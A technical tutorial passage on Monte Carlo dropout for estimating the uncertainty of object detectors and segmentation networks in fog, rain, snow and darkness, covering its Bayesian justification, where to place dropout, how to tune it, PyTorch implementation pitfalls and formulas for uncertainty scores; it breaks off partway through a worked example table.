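# Monte Carlo dropout for estimating perception uncertainty in bad weather and poor light

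## What Monte Carlo dropout is, and what bad weather and darkness do to object recognition

Monte Carlo dropout is a method for estimating how much a neural network's output can be trusted. The network processes the same image many times, with a different random selection of its internal units switched off in each run. If the runs disagree, uncertainty is high and the output may well be wrong. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) named the method and gave its theory. The method is still in common use. For example, *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) uses it as a benchmark for a newer technique. Driving is an obvious application because car cameras have to work in fog, rain, snow, glare and darkness, while most of the images used to train driving networks show clear days.

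Recognition can mean three tasks. Image classification gives the whole picture one label. Object detection draws a box around each object and gives each box a class and a confidence score. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel as road, sidewalk, person and so on.

The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, it averages precision (the share of boxes that are right) over the levels of recall (the share of real objects found), then takes the mean over classes. A box counts as right only if it overlaps the true box enough. The variant mAP50 requires an intersection over union of at least 0.50, meaning that the area the two boxes share is at least half the area they cover together. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) applies the same ratio to pixel labelling. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the prediction and the truth assign to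 the class by the number that either assigns to it, then averages the results over classes.

### Why a single confidence score is not enough

These networks already produce a number that looks like confidence. In a typical classifier, the last step, called softmax, turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers only compare the known classes with each other, so an image that resembles none of them still gets a full set of probabilities. Gal and Ghahramani illustrate this with an idealised two-class problem in which all the training data lie in a narrow range. For a point far outside that range, the network extrapolates and softmax gives one class a probability of 1.

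*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) tested softmax confidence in real bad weather and at night. Its dataset holds 4,006 street images from Switzerland, about a thousand each in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. Annotators labelled each image twice, first from the image alone and then with the help of the video and a clear-weather picture of the same place. Pixels whose label changed between the two rounds count as unreadable. The paper scores networks on a version of mIoU that rewards low confidence on unreadable pixels and high confidence elsewhere. The segmentation network DeepLabv3+ scored 67.8 with its softmax confidence, lower than the 70.0 it scored with confidence fixed at 100 per cent everywhere. A perfect map of the unreadable pixels would have raised its score to 73.3.

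Some detectors do much better in such tests. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images only and tested them on ACDC. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), which groups detections by confidence and averages the gap between the stated confidence and the share that were correct. Three YOLO detectors stayed below 0.03 in every condition, including night, while the ECE of DETR, a transformer-based detector, rose from 0.44 on clear days to 0.58 at night. But ECE covers only the boxes a detector draws, so it doesn't count missed objects. The smallest YOLO model detected only 9 per cent of buses at night.

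### From dropout to repeated passes

Dropout was first used to reduce overfitting, which happens when a large network fits its training images too closely and does worse on new ones. At each training step, it sets randomly chosen units to zero so that the network cannot learn to depend on one fixed combination of them. The drop rate, p, is the probability that a unit is set to zero, although Gal and Ghahramani use p for the probability of keeping a unit. Dropout is ordinarily turned off after training. All units then stay active, rescaling the weights compensates for the larger number of active units, and the network always gives the same answer for the same image.

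Monte Carlo dropout leaves the random switching on. Each run of this kind is a stochastic forward pass: draw a random set of units to drop, run the image through what is left, record the class probabilities. After T passes, average them:

p(class c | image) ≈ (1/T) × Σ softmax_c(f(image, W_t)), for t = 1 to T

Here f is the network and W_t is the set of weights that remain active on pass t. Suppose that five passes over a clear picture of a car give "car" a probability of 0.95, 0.96, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.95, while five passes over a grey shape in fog give 0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9. A single run with dropout off might return 0.9 for both pictures. The repeated passes average 0.95 for the first and 0.6 for the second, and the scatter in the second set is a further sign that the prediction is uncertain.

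Gal and Ghahramani acknowledge that averaging over passes was already known in 2015. Their contribution was to argue that a network trained with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting. The spread between passes can therefore be interpreted as a measure of the model's uncertainty. The method also requires no change to a network that already uses dropout, which largely explains its popularity.

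Five months later, *Bayesian SegNet* (Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla, 2015) applied the idea to pixel labelling. It used the mean of the passes as the segmentation and their variance as a map of uncertainty. On street and indoor scenes, the variance was highest along the borders of objects and on visually ambiguous things such as cyclists and pedestrians. Sampling also improved segmentation by 2 to 3 per cent on several architectures. The paper did not test the method in bad weather.

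### What weather and light do to the image

Fog is the condition with the tidiest physics. In an earlier paper from the ACDC group, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, computed artificial fog for clear street photographs with a standard optical model:

observed pixel = clear pixel × t + atmospheric light × (1 − t)

transmission t = exp(−β × distance)

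The coefficient β sets the thickness of the fog. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 0.05, which is about 3/β. Fog is defined as visibility under 1 km, so β is at least 0.003 per metre. The densest setting in *SynFog* (2024), a synthetic dataset, is 0.02 per metre, which gives 150 m of visibility. In that fog, 37 per cent of the light from a car 50 m away reaches the camera, and 14 per cent from a car 100 m away. The rest of the pixel's value comes from the fog's grey glow.

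Recognition depends on contrast, which fog reduces. In the formula, the glow is the same for two surfaces at the same distance, so the difference between them shrinks by the factor t. Two surfaces that differ by 20 grey levels in a clear 8-bit image differ by only one at the limit of visibility, a difference that sensor noise can easily hide. The model assumes uniform fog and uniform daylight, so it is a poor guide to fog around street lamps. Papers still rely on it, including *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026).

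A raindrop that falls close to the camera moves during the exposure and leaves a streak in the image. Drops on the lens or windscreen are worse because they stay put and distort whatever lies behind them.

Falling snow and snow on the ground both hide edges. Sakaridis and colleagues found in ACDC that road and sidewalk were hardest to label in snow, probably because snow cover makes the two look alike.

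At night the sensor collects little light, so random noise makes up a larger part of each pixel's value. Accuracy drops most for classes that are dark or badly lit. Even a network trained on night images scored an IoU of only 54 for traffic signs at night in the ACDC dataset, compared with at least 72 in fog, rain and snow.

Unlike darkness, low sun drives pixels to their maximum value, so everything inside the saturated patch appears the same white. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) opens with a related failure, the fatal crash of May 2016 in which an assisted-driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Glare is also the condition with the weakest data. ACDC has no category for it, and the synthetic driving dataset in *MUAD* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) has a special sun set of 102 test images,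 but with the sun directly overhead.

The table shows the losses Mahin and colleagues measured for their five detectors alongside the results for DeepLabv3+ in ACDC. The "clear" segmentation network was trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in good weather.

| Condition | Detectors trained on clear days: loss of mAP50 | DeepLabv3+ trained on clear days: mIoU | DeepLabv3+ trained on that condition: mIoU |
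|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0 to 3% | 45.7 | 68.7 |
| Rain | 19 to 35% | 50.0 | 73.5 |
| Snow | 16 to 24% | 42.0 | 70.5 |
| Night | 50 to 63% | 25.0 | 59.2 |

Night is the worst condition in every column. The fog figure for detectors could hide a real loss, because Mahin and colleagues took their clear-weather baseline from a different dataset, BDD100K. Its test images contain about 11 cars each, against about 4 in the foggy ACDC images, and emptier scenes may be easier. In *GroupEnsemble* (2026), which compared the same street scenes with and without synthetic fog, an ordinary single-pass detector fell from 37.8 mAP on Cityscapes to 26.1 on the foggy version, and its calibration error rose from 11.8 to 17.1.

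### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a dispute over weather

Kendall and Gal brought the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to computer vision, and most later work uses it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, so more training data of the right kind would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from information missing in the image, which more training data cannot restore. Disagreement between dropout passes is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty.

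Fog can cause both, because it wipes out contrast, which is a loss of information, and makes the image unlike anything in a clear-weather training set, which is a distribution shift. The ACDC results roughly separate the two. Training on foggy images raised DeepLabv3+'s score in fog from 45.7 to 68.7, so much of the failure was reducible. A network trained only on the rain images reached 65.2 in fog, which suggests that most of the gain came from things the ACDC images share, such as the camera and the Swiss roads, and only three or four points from having seen fog. Training on the matching condition made a larger difference at night, where the network trained on night images scored 59.2 and the best network trained on another condition scored 46.0.

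Training does not remove all of the difficulty, either. HRNet, the strongest network in the ACDC comparison, was trained on all four conditions together and still scored 65.3 at night, against 74.7 or more in each of the others. A perfect map of the unreadable pixels would also help most at night.

Researchers disagree about whether the uncertainty caused by bad weather is aleatoric or epistemic. Franchi and colleagues assign unseen weather to aleatoric uncertainty and keep epistemic uncertainty for objects whose class or appearance is new. They present this as a hypothesis and designed MUAD around it. But MUAD's training images contain only normal weather, so its fog, rain and snow are as new to the network as its unfamiliar objects, such as bears and food stands. Sakaridis and colleagues use both descriptions in *ACDC*, referring to inherent "aleatory uncertainty" in bad-weather images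 and to a large domain shift.

Kendall and Gal disagree, arguing that epistemic uncertainty rises on images unlike the training data and that aleatoric uncertainty does not. In their main test, a network trained on street scenes labelled indoor rooms, and its epistemic measure rose almost ninefold. Indoor rooms, however, differ from the training scenes much more than foggy streets do. Their claim about aleatoric uncertainty has weaker support. The aleatoric measure barely moved in depth estimation, but it more than doubled in the segmentation test, from 0.111 to 0.264.

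The aleatoric reading has a further difficulty, because in Kendall and Gal's method the network learns how noisy each kind of input is from its training images. A network trained only on images from clear days has not learned how noisy fog images are, so its aleatoric estimate for them is an extrapolation, like its other outputs.

The choice of label affects how we expect the method to behave. If bad weather only removed information, every pass could return the same flat probabilities, even in the thickest fog. If it acts as a shift away from the training data, the passes should give different results. Real fog and darkness do some of each, in proportions that vary with the network and its training set. Definitions alone therefore cannot predict whether the uncertainty score rises when recognition gets worse, and experiments are needed to find out.

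## Choosing where dropout goes, at what rate, and how to train it

The results of any Monte Carlo dropout experiment depend on both the network and its dropout settings. The same detector can produce a low uncertainty score with dropout in one late layer and a much higher one with dropout throughout. Theory gives some guidance on these settings, but most of the useful advice comes from trial and error.

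### Why training with dropout approximates a Bayesian model

Before training, a Bayesian network's distribution over its weights, W, is the prior, P(W), usually a Gaussian centred on zero. The training data, D, turn the prior into the posterior:

P(W | D) = P(D | W) × P(W) / P(D)

Here P denotes a probability, and p is still the drop rate. To make a prediction, the network averages the answers of all weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability. Computing the posterior requires P(D), the probability of the training labels averaged over every possible W. Vision networks typically have more than ten million weights, so P(D) is an integral in more than ten million dimensions, which nobody can compute.

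Variational inference avoids the integral by choosing a simpler distribution, q, and adjusting it until it is as close as possible to the posterior. The q that Gal and Ghahramani chose is dropout itself. For each layer,

W = M × diag(z), where each z_j is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise

M is an ordinary matrix of learned weights, and z has one entry for each unit that feeds the layer. Setting z_j to 0 zeroes column j of M, which has the same effect as switching off unit j. Drawing weights from q is therefore the same as running the network with dropout on. All the masked versions of the network share one M, whereas a Gaussian q needs a mean and a spread for every weight, which doubles the number of parameters.

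The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from the posterior. Computing it directly would require the posterior, but an identity offers a way round:

log P(D) = ELBO + KL(q ‖ posterior)

ELBO = average over q of log P(D | W) − KL(q ‖ prior)

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) can never exceed log P(D), the log of the "evidence", because a KL divergence is never negative. Since P(D) does not depend on q, any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the KL divergence between q and the posterior by the same amount.

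Ordinary dropout training approximately maximises the ELBO. The average of log P(D | W) measures how well the masked networks fit the training labels. One random mask per image gives an unbiased estimate of it, and the negative log probability of the correct label is the usual cross-entropy loss. So each training step that lowers the loss with dropout on improves the fit. The KL divergence from the prior acts as a penalty on large weights. For wide layers, Gal and Ghahramani approximate it as a constant plus

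(1 − p) × l² / 2 × (sum of the squared weights in M)

This has the same form as weight decay, the penalty on squared weights that most training recipes already include. Here l is the prior length-scale, and the prior gives the weights a standard deviation of 1/l. A short length-scale allows large weights, so the output can change quickly with the input.

Matching this penalty to the weight decay used in training gives a formula for the noise level:

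τ = (1 − p) × l² / (2Nλ)

N is the number of training examples, λ is the weight decay, and τ is the precision, which is one divided by the variance of the output noise. The original has p in place of 1 − p because it uses the opposite convention for p. Suppose a network that estimates distances has 10,000 training examples, p = 0.2, λ = 0.0001 and l = 1. Then τ is 0.4 and the noise variance is 2.5. The total variance for a new image is 2.5 plus the variance between the passes. Halving the weight decay would halve the noise variance to 1.25.

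For classification, Gal and Ghahramani set τ to 1, so the formula instead gives the weight decay, λ = (1 − p) × l² / (2N). With the same p, l and N, λ is 0.00004, and it should halve if the training set doubles. In practice, people usually choose λ for accuracy and accept the length-scale the formula then implies.

### Where the argument is loose

The weak step is the penalty, which is the KL divergence between the dropout distribution q and the Gaussian prior. q gives a positive probability to weights of exactly zero, but a Gaussian prior gives any exact value probability zero. Because the KL divergence depends on the ratio between the two distributions, it is infinite whatever M is. The objective is then infinite everywhere and cannot be used to rank one set of weights above another.

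Gal and Ghahramani avoid this by using a q made of narrow Gaussians of width σ, for which the divergence is finite but goes to infinity as σ goes to zero. They set σ to about the smallest number a computer can represent, where the term that diverges is a large constant that has no effect on training. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018) confirms that the standard objective is undefined for dropout, but proves that this remedy can be made rigorous by replacing the usual divergence with a modified one, the "quasi-KL". In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) choose a prior that is itself discrete, a Gaussian cut into small steps, so that the divergence is finite from the start. Müller and colleagues call the divergence ill-posed and treat weight decay as a stand-in for it. These repairs justify the training objective, but they do not show that the best q of this form resembles the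 true posterior.

The proof assumes dropout before every layer of weights, but few networks have that. Even Gal and Ghahramani's own test on handwritten digits applied dropout only before the last fully connected layer. A layer without dropout has a single fixed set of weights, so the method captures uncertainty about the weights only in layers that have dropout. If the early layers of a detector fail to pick up a pedestrian in fog, and dropout comes only later, all the passes use the same poor features.

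### Dropping units, patches or whole blocks

Many detectors have no dropout layers to switch on. Older vision networks usually had them in the fully connected layers at the end, which held most of the parameters, but detectors such as YOLO are built mainly from convolutional layers. These slide small filters across the image to produce feature maps, grids in which each cell records how strongly a pattern appears at that place. Using Monte Carlo dropout on such a detector requires editing its code to insert dropout layers, then fine-tuning it, or continuing its training from the existing weights.

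Dropping single units is less effective in convolutional layers because neighbouring cells of a feature map respond to overlapping parts of the image and carry much the same information. *DropCluster* (2020) explains that when dropout removes one cell, the next layer can recover most of the lost information from the cells around it. The forward passes therefore differ less than one would expect from the drop rate.

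*DropBlock* (2018) removes square patches instead. It picks random seed cells and sets a square around each one to zero. With a block size of 1 it is close to ordinary dropout, and with a block as large as the feature map it removes whole channels. The method was at first a training aid, turned off after training. A fixed rate throughout training did not work well, so the rate starts low and rises gradually. According to the survey *Avoiding Overfitting* (2022), DropBlock improved the accuracy of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, by almost 2 per cent and the average precision of the detector RetinaNet by more than 1.5 points.

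The rate needs checking because some code defines it as the share of the map to remove and some as the probability of a seed. With 7 × 7 blocks, up to 49 seeds can remove any given cell, so a seed probability of 0.1 would leave only about 0.6 per cent of the map (0.9⁴⁹). Removing about a tenth of the map requires a seed probability near 0.002.

Deepshikha, Srijith and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo DropBlock for Modelling Uncertainty in Object Detection*, kept DropBlock on at test time and averaged over passes. They extended the variational argument to cover this, using a variational distribution q that sets whole blocks of filter weights to zero. On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, Monte Carlo dropout lowered accuracy by about two points, but Monte Carlo DropBlock did not lower it. Their YOLOv4 detector scored 0.648 mAP50 with Monte Carlo DropBlock, 0.643 without any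 dropout and 0.628 with Monte Carlo dropout. For YOLOv5x the figures were 0.702, 0.690 and 0.669.

Their evidence on uncertainty is weaker. They trained detectors on Pascal VOC, a dataset with 20 classes, tested them on COCO and counted higher entropy as better. YOLOv5's entropy was 0.315 without dropout, 0.350 with Monte Carlo dropout and 0.390 with Monte Carlo DropBlock. But they don't report entropy on familiar Pascal VOC images, so a detector that had become less confident about everything would score just as well. Sampling also improved calibration very little. In YOLOv5x, the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the truth, fell from 0.352 to 0.337 with DropBlock active only in training, and to 0.335 with it active at test time too.

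Stochastic depth works on a larger scale. Many deep networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input:

output = input + b × F(input)

F is the computation inside the block. Stochastic depth sets b to 0 at random, so the input passes through unchanged and the network is one block shorter. *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, which introduced the technique in 2016, increases the drop rate steadily with depth:

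drop rate of block k = (k / L) × drop rate of the last block

L is the number of blocks. With 54 blocks and a final rate of 0.5, the first block drops out about 1 per cent of the time, and about 40 blocks are active on average. Early blocks have low rates because all later blocks depend on their output. *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) found that networks trained this way tolerate skipped blocks after deployment, and a Monte Carlo version needs that tolerance.

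Müller and colleagues built that version for object detection by continuing to skip blocks at test time. Unlike dropout, it works only in networks with skip connections, which carry a block's input directly past it.

### Where to put it in three detectors

The same study compared all three techniques in three detectors. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may hold an object, then classifies them. YOLOv8x predicts boxes and classes in one step, and RT-DETRx also does this in one step, but with a transformer. Müller and colleagues inserted the random layers into the backbone, the part of a detector that extracts features. They tried drop rates from 0.01 to 0.25 in early blocks, late blocks or all blocks.

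They scored uncertainty with the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). They discarded detections one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the precision of the remaining detections over these steps. A high AUARC means that wrong boxes tend to be discarded first. The table gives the setting with the best balance of accuracy and AUARC for each combination. The mAP here is averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so it is lower than mAP50.

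| Detector | Technique | Layers | Drop rate | mAP | ECE | AUARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Unit dropout | All | 0.20 | 0.270 | 0.213 | 0.680 |
| Faster R-CNN | DropBlock | All | 0.20 | 0.258 | 0.200 | 0.653 |
| Faster R-CNN | Stochastic depth | Layer 4 | 0.10 | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.741 |
| YOLOv8x | Unit dropout | Last 15 | 0.20 | 0.505 | 0.060 | 0.668 |
| YOLOv8x | DropBlock | Last | 0.05 | 0.473 | 0.063 | 0.771 |
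| YOLOv8x | Stochastic depth | First 15 | 0.05 | 0.496 | 0.035 | 0.778 |
| RT-DETRx | Unit dropout | Last 6 | 0.20 | 0.484 | 0.088 | 0.726 |
| RT-DETRx | DropBlock | Last | 0.20 | 0.420 | 0.077 | 0.813 |
| RT-DETRx | Stochastic depth | Last 6 | 0.20 | 0.463 | 0.073 | 0.784 |

Unit dropout gave the highest mAP in every detector, but stochastic depth ranked errors better than unit dropout. Part of that advantage may come from the confidence threshold, below which a detector discards its boxes. A higher threshold generally raises AUARC, and stochastic depth had the higher threshold in Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8x. In RT-DETRx, where the thresholds were equal, stochastic depth still had the higher AUARC, 0.784 to 0.726. All the scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the settings were chosen on the same COCO validation images used to calculate the scores.

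The best layers for dropout differed between detectors. With unit dropout in a single layer of RT-DETRx, the last layer beat the first on both measures, with an ECE of 0.042 against 0.073 and an AUARC of 0.894 against 0.822. For Faster R-CNN, the first layer was slightly better on both, with an ECE of 0.236 against 0.254 and an AUARC of 0.680 against 0.672. For YOLOv8x, the first layer gave better calibration (an ECE of 0.057 against 0.064), but the last gave much better error ranking (an AUARC of 0.824 against 0.725).

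These figures are averages over all settings that kept a minimum level of accuracy, so they are not comparable with those in the table. They also leave out failures, because a layer that tolerates only mild dropout contributes only its mild settings. The paper gives no measure of spread, so I would not draw conclusions from a gap as small as Faster R-CNN's.

Applying DropBlock in the early layers of YOLOv8x reduced performance so much that the study left those settings out of the comparison. In RT-DETRx, DropBlock did much worse in the first layer (ECE 0.454, AUARC 0.197) than in the last (ECE 0.037, AUARC 0.897). Deepshikha and colleagues had also found that early DropBlock sharply reduced performance, and they placed theirs just before the prediction head, the part of the detector that outputs boxes. This is probably because early layers detect the edges and textures that all later features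 depend on, so later layers can't recover the information lost when a patch is dropped.

There is no fixed rule for segmentation networks either. Kendall and colleagues found by grid search that Bayesian SegNet did best with dropout in its middle layers. When Gal and colleagues let a different segmentation network learn its own dropout rates, the rates were near zero in the first and middle layers and highest in the second and last. Anyone adding dropout to a new architecture should expect to test at least three versions, with dropout in the early layers, the late layers and all layers.

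### How long to fine-tune

The variational argument applies only to weights trained with the random dropout masks. A network trained without dropout has not been trained to work with a fifth of its units dropped, so disagreement between its forward passes may reflect only the effect of removing units.

Müller and colleagues started from weights trained on COCO and fine-tuned the whole of Faster R-CNN for 12 epochs (passes through the training set). In YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx, they updated only the modified layers, for 20 epochs. The length of fine-tuning mattered because, after minimal fine-tuning, the detectors were so fragile that they worked only with drop rates near 0.01, which the researchers call impractically low. At that rate, about 99 per cent of the units are unchanged on each forward pass, so the predictions can differ only slightly between passes.

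A small experiment by Gal and Ghahramani suggests why longer training helps. They fitted networks with drop rates of 0.1 and 0.2 to about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Early in training, the network with the lower rate gave lower uncertainty, but by the end the two networks' uncertainty estimates were almost indistinguishable. The spread between passes depends on the size of the weights as well as the drop rate, so the weights can compensate for a different rate if they have time to adjust. It is unknown whether this holds for a large detector.

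One result is evidence against the need to retrain. Deepshikha and colleagues also applied DropBlock only at test time, to detectors trained without it. This did not reduce accuracy, and YOLOv4's mAP50 rose from 0.643 to 0.652. But the dropout was mild, with 3 × 3 patches at one late point in the network. The result shows that a detector can remain accurate with untrained dropout there, but leaves open whether the spread of its predictions reflects its uncertainty.

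### Setting the drop rate

Practitioners usually choose the dropout rate by training the network at several rates and keeping the one that performs best on validation images. Based on the table above, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 are reasonable rates to try first on a detector. In Faster R-CNN, rates of about 0.1 gave the highest mAP, and rates of about 0.3 lowered accuracy a lot without improving the uncertainty estimates. Small networks may need much lower rates. Gal and Ghahramani used 0.05 and 0.005 in networks with 50 hidden units.

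The best dropout rate depends on the metric used to choose it. Deepshikha and colleagues tried rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with three patch sizes and chose 0.1 with 7 × 7 patches because that combination gave the best mAP. These were the lowest rate and the largest patch they tried, so the real optimum may lie outside the range they searched. mAP also measures the accuracy of the boxes rather than the quality of the uncertainty estimates, so it tends to favour rates that disturb the network little. Log-likelihood, the log of the probability given to the correct answer, is a better criterion because it heavily penalises confident mistakes.

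Searching is expensive when a single training run takes days. With five candidate rates and a free choice in each of four layers, there are already 625 combinations. *Concrete Dropout* avoids this by learning a rate for each layer during training. The penalty for a layer with K input units becomes, up to a constant factor,

(1 − p) × l² / 2 × (sum of the squared weights) − K × H(p)

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

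H(p) is the entropy of a single on/off switch and is highest at p = 0.5. When the drop rate p is fixed, H(p) is constant and does not affect training. When p can change, the entropy term pushes it up towards 0.5, while fitting the data pushes it down, more strongly as the amount of data grows. In a test with artificial data, the learned rates were near 0.5 with 10 examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Epistemic uncertainty should fall in this way as data are added, but a hand-set rate cannot adjust to the amount of data.

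Learning p by gradient descent requires one more trick, because a switch that is either on or off has no useful gradient. Gal and colleagues replace it with a smooth version:

z = sigmoid((log p − log(1 − p) + log u − log(1 − u)) / t)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, z is how far the unit is switched off, and t is a small constant, 0.1 in their code. Most values of z are close to 0 or 1, but a slight change in p changes z slightly, so gradient descent can adjust p.

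On CamVid, a set of road scenes, a DenseNet segmentation network scored 65.8 mIoU without dropout, 67.2 with Monte Carlo dropout at a hand-tuned rate of 0.2, and 67.4 when it learned the rates during training. Calibration also improved, and starting rates from 0.05 to 0.5 led to similar results. The accuracy gain over a good hand-set rate is tiny, so the main benefit is needing one training run instead of many. The user still has to set the strength of the weight and entropy terms. The learned rate also depends on the training images, so a network trained on many clear-day pictures may settle on a low rate, which would make its predictions vary less in fog it has never seen. The CamVid test does not cover this case.

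*Rate-In* (2024) sets dropout rates at inference, separately for each layer and each image. It treats dropout as noise in a communication channel, measures how much information each layer's features lose to that noise, and adjusts the rate accordingly. This is useful because the same rate can be harmless for one image and ruinous for another. It also complicates weather tests, because if a foggy image gets a different rate from a clear one, a difference in their scores reflects the change of rate as well as the fog. Recording the rates along with the scores and repeating the test with fixed rates would help separate the two effects.

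### Signs of a bad setting

The first check is to compare the averaged prediction with the original network's on clear images. Losing a point or two of mAP is normal, but a collapse means that the rate is too high, the fine-tuning was too short or the random layers come too early. If accuracy falls even at very low rates, the scaling may be wrong. A dropout layer has to divide the surviving units by 1 − p to preserve the average signal strength. A custom layer that omits this step at p = 0.2 weakens the signal by a fifth on average.

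If repeated passes over the same image give identical outputs, dropout is off. If the outputs differ only slightly on every image, including those the network gets wrong, the dropout rate is probably too low or dropout is in a place where it has little effect. The opposite problem is a large spread between passes on clear, easy images that the network gets right. Most of that spread comes from dropout's random switching, and it can hide any further increase in fog or at night.

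A detector can also get a good uncertainty score while missing objects. With DropBlock, RT-DETRx had its best AUARC in the table (0.813) but also its worst mAP (0.420). In one bad-weather example, Müller and colleagues saw DropBlock miss cars that the other two techniques found. AUARC covers only the boxes a detector draws, so a setting that suppresses doubtful objects can improve the score by leaving fewer mistakes to rank. Recall therefore has to be checked at every setting.

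## Running the passes and turning them into an uncertainty score

Once a network has suitable dropout layers, the code has to keep dropout on while everything else behaves as it normally does after training. A formula then has to reduce the probabilities from T passes to one number. Either step can go wrong without producing an error message.

### The procedure

For an image classifier, or for each pixel in a segmentation network, the steps are:

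1. Put the whole network in evaluation mode, which turns dropout off and freezes batch normalisation.
2. Switch only the dropout layers back to training mode.
3. Resize and normalise the image once, so that every pass receives the same input.
4. Run T stochastic forward passes, with new random masks each time and no updates to the weights.
5. Keep the full set of class probabilities from each pass, not just the winning class.
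6. Average the probabilities. The class with the highest average is the prediction.
7. Compute an uncertainty score, and flag the prediction if the score exceeds a threshold chosen on validation images.

Each pass of an object detector returns its own list of boxes, so the code has to match the boxes that belong to the same object before averaging.

The most common mistake is to replace steps 1 and 2 with a single command that puts the whole network in training mode. This turns dropout on, but it also changes how batch normalisation layers behave. These layers subtract a mean from each feature and divide by a standard deviation. In training mode, they take both statistics from the current batch of images instead of using the stored running averages, as they do in evaluation mode. A contributor to *Dropout at test time in densenet*, a discussion on the forum of the PyTorch software library,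 warns that training mode also alters the stored statistics.

In training mode, PyTorch's batch normalisation by default moves its stored average a tenth of the way towards the new values on every pass. After 20 passes over one foggy picture, only 12 per cent of the average learned in training would remain (0.9²⁰), and the altered network would then process all later images. Each prediction would also depend on the other images in the batch. Rescaling a foggy image's features by their own statistics can also restore some of the contrast that fog removed, so accuracy and uncertainty both change for a reason unrelated to dropout.

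The opposite mistake is to stop after step 1, which leaves dropout off, so every pass gives the same output. It came up in another PyTorch thread, *Turn off batch-norm but leave dropout on*.

Step 2 can also fail if the code doesn't find every dropout layer. One function in the DenseNet thread looks for layers whose type has a name beginning with "Dropout", so it would miss layers named DropBlock or StochasticDepth. It also misses dropout written as a function call inside the network's code, and the contributor who pointed this out had to rewrite that part of DenseNet. Among ready-made tools, torchbayesian's *enable_mc_dropout* switches on PyTorch's standard dropout layers and leaves all others in their current mode, so the user has to select evaluation mode first. Lightning UQ Box's *Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.mc_dropout* starts from training mode and then returns the batch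 normalisation layers to evaluation mode. With any tool, it is enough to check that two passes over the same image differ and that the stored batch normalisation averages are the same before and after.

Step 5 can use a lot of memory in segmentation. With 11 classes and an image of 360 × 480 pixels, 50 passes produce about 95 million probabilities, or 380 MB. Keeping running totals avoids storing them all. The entropy scores below need only the sum of the probabilities for each class and the sum of the entropies of the passes. The variance also needs the sum of the squared probabilities.

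### Formulas for the scores

Let P_t(c) be the probability of class c on pass t. The mean probability is

P̄(c) = (1/T) × Σ_t P_t(c)

Predictive entropy measures how evenly the mean probabilities are spread over the classes:

H = −Σ_c P̄(c) × log₂ P̄(c)

Entropy is zero when one class has a probability of 1, and it is highest when all classes are equally likely. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, and the maximum is 1 bit for two classes and about 3.5 bits for 11. Much code uses natural logarithms instead, which give 0.693 where base 2 gives 1, so a threshold from one program may not suit another.

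Expected entropy reverses the order, computing the entropy of each pass before averaging:

E = (1/T) × Σ_t [−Σ_c P_t(c) × log₂ P_t(c)]

Mutual information is the difference:

I = H − E

The mutual information is never negative. It is zero when all passes give the same probabilities, because averaging then changes nothing and H equals E. If the passes differ, their average is flatter than the typical pass, so H is larger than E and the mutual information is positive.

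*Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation* (Mukhoti and Gal, 2018) used a version of DeepLabv3+ with four dropout layers to compute predictive entropy (H) and mutual information (I) for every pixel, giving two uncertainty maps the same size as the image. It treats mutual information as epistemic uncertainty and predictive entropy as epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty combined. That would make expected entropy the aleatoric part, although the two parts do not always separate cleanly in practice.

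The variance of class c across the passes is

V(c) = (1/T) × Σ_t (P_t(c) − P̄(c))²

This gives one number per class, and these numbers can be combined in several ways. Bayesian SegNet used the mean of the standard deviations over all classes. With many classes, that mean can be low even when the passes disagree. If there are 11 classes and the passes disagree only about whether a pixel is road or sidewalk, the other nine classes contribute almost nothing and lower the mean. This makes such scores hard to compare between datasets with different numbers of classes.

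The variation ratio needs only the winning class of each pass:

R = 1 − f / T

Here f is the number of passes that predict the most common class. The ratio is easy to compute but coarse. With four passes and two classes, for example, it can only be 0, 0.25 or 0.5. It also ignores how narrowly the top class won in each pass. Another version draws a random label from each pass's probabilities, which accounts for the margin but adds more sampling noise.

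### Four passes over a possible pedestrian

Suppose a network runs four passes to decide whether part of an image shows a pedestrian. The table gives the scores for three sets of results, with entropies and mutual information in bits.

| Probability of "pedestrian" on each pass | Mean | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variance | Variation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
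| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | No clear winner |
| 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 (no pedestrian present) | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.29 is the entropy of a single pass at 0.95 or 0.05:

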